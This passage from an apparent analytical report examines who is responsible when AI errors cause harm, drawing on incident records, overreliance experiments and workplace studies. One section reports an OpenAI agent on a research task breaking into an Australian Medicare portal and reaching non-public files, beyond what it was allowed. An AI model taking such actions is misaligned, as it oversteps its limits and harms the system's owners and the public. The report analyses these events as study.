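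The case is good evidence of a missing check. Somebody in the force saw Copilot's answer and passed it on, when a list of past fixtures would have shown that the match it described never happened. The supporters bore the consequences without having seen the output. The case is weaker evidence that an AI error caused the harm, because the police had also overstated what happened at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The committee might well have made the same decision without the imaginary match, so it is uncertain how much the mistake contributed to the ban.

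South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy in 2026 because its reference list included invented sources. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI-generated material in official or quasi-official documents. The South African draft was published, so outsiders could check it before it took effect, and the main consequences were delay and embarrassment. Few outsiders could read the Birmingham intelligence before the committee acted on it. When a document stays confidential until a decision is made, its first reader may be the only person able to catch an error before then.

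### Harm without a careless reader

Careful readers are sometimes misled too. After PwC published its report on the security of electric vehicles, GPTZero found Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini repeating false claims from it. Someone who followed the link would have reached a genuine report by a famous firm. To discover the error, they would also have had to check PwC's footnotes, which few people would think reasonable. A grounding check would not have caught the error either, because the chatbot's answer matched its source. PwC could have prevented the error before publication.

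On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) describes how the agent made the server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without an account or password. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

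The agent's actions caused the harm before any person had text to read or a decision to make. Nobody took an output at face value, and scepticism among Australian officials would not have stopped it. They could have repaired the flaw in the website, but a flaw in a website does not make its owner the main cause of a break-in.

People were partly responsible for the delay that followed. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity following another incident. It took almost four more weeks to notify Services Australia, emailing a public inbox on 10 September. Staff read the email the next day. The agency alerted Australia's cyber security authority on 15 September and contacted OpenAI on 22 September. OpenAI has said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

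OpenAI had both trained the model and was running it, so the case cannot show which role matters more. The company could have trained the model to stay within its task, restricted the websites the agent could reach, or monitored its activity in real time. The last two are guardrails that a company renting the model could also have used. The breach is therefore evidence against the first claim, that many harms begin with someone acting on an output, but not much evidence against the second, that deployers could often have prevented them. As agents do more work without a person reading each step, such failures are likely to make up a larger part of the record, and advice to "check the output" will apply to less of it.

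### What gets into the records

The records have no denominator, so they don't show how often errors occur. GPTZero says it runs an automated search through public reports from major consulting firms. Unless we know how many reports it scanned, we can't tell whether the four bad ones from PwC are four in ten or four in a thousand. Charlotin's total also doesn't show how many filings used AI and were accurate.

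Academic publishing is one exception. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and published 100 confirmed hallucinated citations from 51 of them. At least 1.1% of the papers were therefore affected, although each had three or more reviewers. GPTZero's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that about half of the 51 were probably written by AI or had relied heavily on it. A rate like this is far more useful than a list of scandals, but it measures errors rather than harm, since a garbled reference at the end of a sound paper may mislead nobody.

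Press coverage also shapes the records. KPMG's report appeared in October 2025, but the AI Incident Database had no entry for it for eight months. GPTZero published its findings on 12 June 2026, KPMG withdrew the report within about a day, and the database's editors created *Incident 1563* (2026) on 30 June, dating it to October. Counts for recent years are therefore incomplete and will rise as old errors come to light. AI errors in a report about AI are also especially newsworthy, while the same errors in a small firm's report on drainage might never reach a newspaper.

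Several records of one event can look like independent confirmation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own incident monitor, and its *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) relies on the same GPTZero investigation as the database entry. The OECD summary, itself written by AI, presents AI as the established source of the errors, while the database's editors call the extent of AI involvement unconfirmed. A researcher who labelled incidents from the OECD summary would be more likely to count the case as overreliance than one who used the database entry.

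The records are biased most strongly towards errors that are easy to check. Anyone can search for a cited paper's title and find that the paper does not exist. A chatbot's wrong advice about a mole leaves no public trace, and a patient whose treatment goes badly may never link the outcome to the advice. This bias makes the second claim look stronger than it is. Outsiders found the false citations with the same simple check that the firms had skipped, so a simple check would have caught almost every recorded case of this kind. Errors that such checks miss are much less likely to be recorded.

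Deployers are also easier to identify from the records than developers. KPMG's name is on its report, but the editors of the incident database could not determine which AI system its staff had used. If one model had produced a third of the false citations in consultancy reports, that would be a good reason to seek a remedy from its developer, but the current records would not show the model's share.

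## Experiments on how people use wrong AI advice

Incident databases seldom include errors that readers catch, so they cannot be used to measure what share of false answers people accept. Experiments can give a better estimate. Researchers know which advice is wrong, often because they planted the errors, and they can compare people who saw it with people who did not.

### How researchers measure reliance

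The standard design comes from older research on human advisers. A participant answers a question, sees advice and then gives a final answer. Some of the advice is deliberately wrong. When there are only a few possible answers, researchers often report the *switch fraction*, the share of disagreements in which the participant switches to the advised answer. Someone who disagrees with an AI on ten questions and adopts its answer on four has a switch fraction of 0.4.

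For numerical estimates they use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant estimates that a clinic sees 40 patients a day, receives advice of 80 and changes the estimate to 70. The weight on the advice is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75, meaning the participant moved three-quarters of the way towards it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) note in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people typically move only about a third of the way towards advice from humans.

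Neither number shows whether the change made the participant's estimate more accurate. If the clinic sees 75 patients, the error shrank from 35 to 5, but if it sees 50, the error grew from 10 to 20. Researchers therefore need to measure reliance on correct advice and on wrong advice separately.

Ibrahim and colleagues explain that both measures fit conversations with a language model poorly. The measures require a first answer from the person and a separate piece of advice, but someone who asks a chatbot about a mole may have no first answer, and after six messages the chatbot may have changed what they are asking. One reply can contain the right opening hours, sensible advice about sunscreen and a false credential, and the reader may accept only some of it. Career advice has no correct answer to compare it with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also recording how much of the generated text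 people keep, whether they open the sources and how things turn out days or weeks later. Most recent experiments still use questions with one right answer because such questions make reliance easy to count.

### Puzzles, films and physics

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 359 people in a university laboratory each answered seven such puzzles. A third of them worked alone. The others could consult ChatGPT, and hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

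Shaw and Nave found that people working alone got 45.8% of puzzles right. People with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They consulted it on about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

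The 79.8% cannot be read as the share of people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach by themselves. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong. Participants gave no answer before consulting the chatbot, so nobody can tell which of them changed their minds. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If all of that fall came from the puzzles on which people opened the chat, wrong advice lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points, which is a large effect.

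Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions that few people could answer, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film called *Momo*. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could ask the model declined only 6% of the time. In the third, access to the model cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100. Some people must therefore have given a wrong answer where they would have given a correct one without the model.

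The effect was much the same when the advice appeared unprompted, as AI summaries do in search engines. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. This supports the argument for making developers responsible for how readily a model abstains, because readers who would have admitted ignorance tend to stop doing so when a model guesses. The experiments don't show how often this happens in practice, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the model would get wrong. Stronger models answered most of them correctly.

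Most people take advice from a chatbot more than once, so they might learn to distrust a bad one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with real conversations. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had secretly told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest.

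People learned only when someone told them the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they sided with a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and with a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they sided with the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so they could not recognise a bad adviser from the conversation alone. Outside the laboratory, such feedback is often late or absent. For example, the clinic's visitor might never have found out that Dr Lindqvist was not a dermatologist.

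A good record also made the next error more persuasive. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right four times out of four then persuaded students to accept a false answer in 96% of cases. That is close to a worst case, because the figure comes from the questions students felt least sure about, and the model had instructions to persuade them. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake has no such instructions. The experiment also included only 24 students.

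In the fourth experiment, students accepted advice from a language model more often than from another person (83% against 65%). But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), advice had no such effect. Its 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how much they gave. Perhaps people defer less about their own money than about physics, where they expect someone else to know the answer.

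### Whether expertise protects people

The argument for holding professionals responsible assumes that they can do better than the students and puzzle-solvers, who had little special knowledge. In an early test from 2023, recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Experience helped a good deal, but the share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

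*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a more recent trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In mid-2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole drop came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

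The trial had no group without AI, so the difference in scores combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of correct advice that would have helped. The doctors who received the altered recommendations might have scored no better without ChatGPT. The trial also had no untrained group, so although 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice, it may still have helped.

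Other studies also find that senior clinicians are less likely to accept wrong AI advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, found that those with more advanced training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias, although a sample that small can easily exaggerate an effect.

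Expertise probably helps most when experts can form their own view from the same material, as a radiologist can by looking at the mammogram again. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents has no such material, and experience alone will not show whether an unfamiliar case exists. The lawyer knows better than a lay person where to look it up, but this protects a client only if the lawyer does so. An employer who relies on expert review as a safeguard therefore needs to know whether the task requires experts to judge the material themselves or to check the AI's answer against another source.

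### Correct advice that people ignore

People also reject advice that would have helped them, which researchers call *underreliance*. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did better. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors and AI together were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

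Lay people can have more trouble. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, reports an experiment in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and had to work out what might be wrong and whether to seek care. The three language models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that could use any source it liked. Some people left out important symptoms, and others did not take up a correct suggestion. A deployer who had tested only the models would have overestimated how well people would do with them.

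*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in the same doctors. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches medical literature and links its answers to sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, read CORA's answer and sources, and could then change their answers. CORA's errors were genuine rather than planted. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

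| Situation | Number of decisions | What doctors did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | 171 | Adopted the correct answer 110 times, missed it 61 times |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong | 48 | Kept the correct answer 31 times, gave it up 17 times |

Underreliance therefore led to more wrong answers than overreliance did. By these counts, CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so doctors would have scored five points higher by copying every answer. Copying would still be a bad policy for a hospital, because some errors are much more dangerous than others and doctors who copy everything cannot catch any of them. But a hospital that measures only how often its doctors follow wrong advice will miss the more common mistake of rejecting correct advice.

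### Warnings, links and forced pauses

Suppose a general warning that AI makes mistakes made the doctors a quarter less likely to accept any suggestion from CORA, right or wrong. They would avoid about 4 of the 17 harmful changes but lose about 27 of the 110 helpful ones, so accuracy would fall by about three points. In the Pakistani trial, where half of the altered group's recommendations were wrong, the same warning could easily have raised scores. A warning that lowers all reliance is useful only when people switch to wrong answers more often than to correct ones, and a deployer cannot know that without measuring both.

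Evidence on how real warnings affect behaviour is thinner. Jones and colleagues told all their students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Without feedback, the students still sided with the consistently wrong assistant nearly half the time. No group went without the instruction, so it may have had some effect, but it plainly did not enable people to tell good advice from bad. (Whether a warning protects a company in court is a separate question.)

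Expressions of uncertainty about a particular answer are more promising. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. When it wrote "I'm not sure, but" before its answers, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Such phrases help only if the system uses them when it is more likely to be wrong, and models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy.

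In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and aட score and traffic light for each case. The score was based on ratings from three other models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

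That is one of the better results for any remedy, and a hospital or software firm could build such a signal without retraining the model. But the trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. Half the recommendations were wrong, so a cue might have raised doctors' scores just by making them more cautious. The traffic light will also turn green beside a wrong recommendation if all three models make the same mistake.

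An earlier hope was that explanations would reduce overreliance on AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, which helps to explain such results.

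A link to the clinic's staff page should therefore be a good remedy, since a visitor can read Dr Lindqvist's qualifications in a few seconds. Links to medical papers are harder to use. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

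Chanda and colleagues did not compare doctors who saw links with doctors who saw none, so they cannot show that the links caused these differences. A doctor who already found an answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. The groups are also small. Still, a link that only looks relevant is a weak safeguard, and the doctors who gave up correct answers had looked at the sources. The deployer could check whether the sources support an answer before anyone sees it.

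*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by having them commit to an answer first, wait, or write down why the AI could be wrong. According to the research review in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people found the most effective ones frustrating. However, *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Cognitive forcing did least for people who do not enjoy hard thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, these people were also less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

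A deployer can limit the burden on users by requiring extra checks only where an error would matter most. A nurse who has to justify every routine message will soon type the same few words each time, but one who only has to double-check unusual doses might keep doing so even on a busy shift.

Money and feedback together had the most clearly selective effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people online, half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the share who rejected its wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% of the time instead of 87.6%), and a general warning would be unlikely to produce both improvements.

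Money alone helped less. Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a correct answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one. In their fourth experiment, this raised accuracy among people with AI from 11% to 16%, well below the 27% accuracy of people with the same incentive and no AI. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but Jones and colleagues' results also suggest that feedback accounts for much of the improvement. At a company, feedback would mean telling staff which outputs later turned out to be wrong. The deployer is usually better placed than the individual reader to find that out.

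### From short tasks to workplaces

Experimenters plant many errors in the advice because studying rare errors would require very large samples. As a result, the share of wrong advice in most experiments is far higher than a company would tolerate in a product, though it varies widely.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Result when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half | Accuracy of 31.5%, against 45.8% without AI |
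| Pakistani trial, altered group | 3 of 6 cases | 14 points lower across all six cases than with error-free advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | 45.5% correct among the most experienced, down from 82.3% |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 1 in 8 decisions | Doctors gave up 17 of 48 correct answers |
| Lung pathology trial | 120 of 5,264 observations | 12 cases of harm from adopting the AI's error |

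The last row comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a specialised AI system. The system was wrong in only 2.3% of observations, and about a tenth of those errors led to harm under the researchers' strict definition. Diagnoses became less accurate after AI advice in 0.6% of all observations. A hospital considering that system would learn much more from these figures than from the mammogram study, where nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

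Multiplying the follow rate from one experiment by another product's error rate is not a reliable way to estimate how often that product's users will follow wrong advice. Jones and colleagues found that a good record makes people more willing to accept the next answer, so users of a chatbot that rarely errs may seldom check what it tells them. The pathologists resisted most errors despite the system's good record, perhaps because they were examining the tissue themselves, whereas the clinic's visitor had only the text on her screen.

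Short tasks also leave out much of what happens at work. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use other aids, and Jones and colleagues ruled out search engines and textbooks. Those rules keep other sources from affecting the results, but they prevent participants from looking things up, which would have caught most of the false citations in the consultancy reports. At work, employees can ask colleagues, and protecting their reputation is a stronger incentive than earning 10 cents. In these respects the experiments probably exaggerate overreliance. Participants may also trust a tool more because they assume researchers would not give them a useless one.

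On the other hand, participants in a ten-minute study don't work under the same conditions as someone reviewing the two-hundredth message of a shift. Deadlines are one of the few pressures that researchers have tested directly. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy with AI from 51.9% to 38.9%, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Months of routine use might have a different effect, which a 30-second limit cannot reproduce.

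The experiments are strongest on cause and effect. Doctors in the Pakistani trial were randomly assigned to receive the altered recommendations, so carelessness in one group is unlikely to explain the difference. Wrong advice lowered the scores of trained people who knew it could be wrong, which weakens developers' and deployers' defence that any sensible reader would have checked. Once they know that sensible readers often don't check, they can foresee that people will accept false answers, and test for it. The software firm could have put a false credential into a trial version of the clinic's chatbot, asked thirty volunteers to choose a doctor and counted how many opened the staff page.

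## Studies of AI in everyday professional use

Hospitals and companies seldom let researchers plant errors in the tools their staff depend on, so field researchers usually have to study tools as people already use them. They learn less about causes that way, but more about deadlines, habits and consequences.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

One well-known case predates ChatGPT and involves no language model. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scored inpatients every 15 minutes on their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

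*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, and an alarm could have helped these patients most.

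The two AUC figures differ largely because the teams defined sepsis differently, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way can score well by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

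Epic chose that definition, and a hospital could have asked about it before relying on the figure. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of the model's second version, reports that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how the second version, released in 2022, trains on local data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 stays in four US health systems. The tests are not strictly comparable, but much of the improvement probably came from Epic's redesign, and hospitals could not have achieved the same effect by telling their doctors to be careful.

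The second version still produces many false alarms, and its accuracy varies between institutions, though less than the first version's did. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not have learned from Epic's figure or Michigan's how the alarm would perform on its own wards. The Michigan study measured only the alarm's performance, so it doesn't show how many doctors were reassured when the alarm didn't go off, or whether any patient was harmed as a result.

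### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most of the patients. Its AI Consult tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reviews the record after a clinician enters a diagnosis or prescription and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal. A red one opens a warning that they must acknowledge, but they may then keep their decision. Clinicians therefore form their own view before they see the advice, as in cognitive forcing, but without an extra step.

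From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,849 visits, although its totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

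According to the researchers, the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The raters saw only the written record, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so some of those errors may have been gaps in the notes. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and helped write the paper.

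The effect depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, diagnostic errors fell by only 6% and treatment errors by 4%, and neither reduction was statistically significant. Clinicians who saw the red warnings left about as many unresolved as colleagues whose warnings were recorded but not shown. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their record on red warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Penda used the same underlying model throughout, so this is good evidence that a deployer can make a large difference. Consultations also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

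Fewer documented errors did not clearly lead to better outcomes for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of a nearly identical tool with 9,691 patients at Penda, which began four days after that study ended. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. So few treatments failed in either group that the trial can't rule out a modest benefit.

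A panel of experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. This time nobody offered clinicians extra incentives to use the tool. Like the dermatology doctors who rejected CORA's correct answers, they more often erred by relying on the tool too little than too much.

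In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get advice. The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, 67 of which clinicians had adopted fully or partly. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result. The most common fault in the potentially harmful responses was an unsuitable medicine. Only 50 of all the responses contained hallucinations, such as reading "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". A filter for hallucinations would therefore have missed at least 65 of the 115 potentially harmful responses.

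Penda had itself audited 100 cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, as the later review found, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 3 in 10,000. Penda's reviewers probably applied a more lenient standard or happened to examine a different mix of requests. Counting only the 37 responses that the later reviewers considered a major safety concern raises the chance to about 8%.

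### Unchecked work in surveys and chat logs

Penda's managers could see which warnings their clinicians left unresolved. Most employers have no such record, so researchers often ask workers directly. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). In the Australian results (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), 57% admitted relying on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% said AI had led them to make mistakes. The results also showed that 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, so a written policy alone is a weak safeguard.

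These figures describe workers rather than outputs. Someone who skipped the check on one routine email and someone who never checks anything could both be among the 57%. People may also hide a habit that could get them fired, or fail to notice mistakes that AI caused. The survey is good evidence that unchecked use is common, but it doesn't measure what share of AI-assisted work goes unchecked or how much of that work is wrong.

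Conversation logs don't depend on users' memory or honesty, but they record only what users type. A lawyer who looks up a chatbot's citation in a legal database leaves no trace in the chat. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, so he would have looked careful in the log. Counting how often users challenge the chatbot would therefore include his useless check but miss the database search.

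Logs are more informative about extreme dependence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might be weakening users' hold on reality or control over their own choices. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some cases, the chatbot wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. The low rate does not contradict the survey, because this category is much narrower than accepting a wrong answer and few of the examples resemble office work.

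Users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a company that judges its chatbot by user ratings could make the problem worse. Ratings were also a poor guide at Penda. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the AI Consult responses they rated, yet for the first month they resolved hardly more red warnings than colleagues who could not see the warnings.

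### Small businesses that check before release

Some workers routinely check AI output. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, including a law firm, a fashion company and an outdoor guide service. The paper uses the term "release work" for what people do to make a draft safe to send to a client. This includes checking the draft against professional standards, finding real sources when the chatbot's references fail, and deciding which tasks not to give to AI at all. One legal advocate used ChatGPT to get past a mental block when drafting a clause, then rewrote all of it. A financial consultant said work that used to take two hours now took 30 to 40 minutes, but the drafts still needed revision.

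The researchers, who work at Microsoft, suggest that small firms have a clear incentive to check AI output, because the person using the tool often also answers to the client. Twelve of the 27 people studied owned or had founded their business. In a large consultancy, the junior employee who prompts the chatbot, the partner who signs the report and the client who relies on it may never discuss any of its footnotes.

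The interviews show that ordinary workers without a compliance department can build sensible checks, but not how often those checks catch errors, because the researchers relied mainly on what people told them and chose people who already used AI at least three times a week. The interviews took place from July to October 2023, when chatbots made more obvious mistakes about local places, languages and institutions. Spotting such a mistake reminds readers to check the rest. If later models make fewer of them, the habit of checking may fade, much as students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues became easier to mislead after a run of good advice. Some interviewees also warned that drafts were harder to judge on subjects they didn't know well, which is often when people most want help.

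### Twice the code and less human review

Software companies keep unusually good records of who checked what. A programmer submits a proposed change to shared code, called a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reviews it before it goes in. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set out to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

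| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The researchers estimate that AI accounted for between half and all of the increase in output. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Such approvals leave no evidence that anyone read the code, though the reviewers may have read it.

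If human review had been catching many serious errors, more of them should have gotten through as review declined. The usual sign of such errors is a *revert*, a change that undoes an earlier one, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against the assumption that less human checking soon leads to visible failures, at least at a company that adds automated checks and has skilled staff.

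A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. Suppose a team merges 100 changes, ten of them faulty, and reverts four. After adopting AI, it merges 200 changes, 30 of them faulty, but reverts only eight because fewer people are reading the code. The revert rate is 4% both times, but the share of faulty changes has risen from 10% to 15%, and the number of faults left in the code has risen from six to 22.

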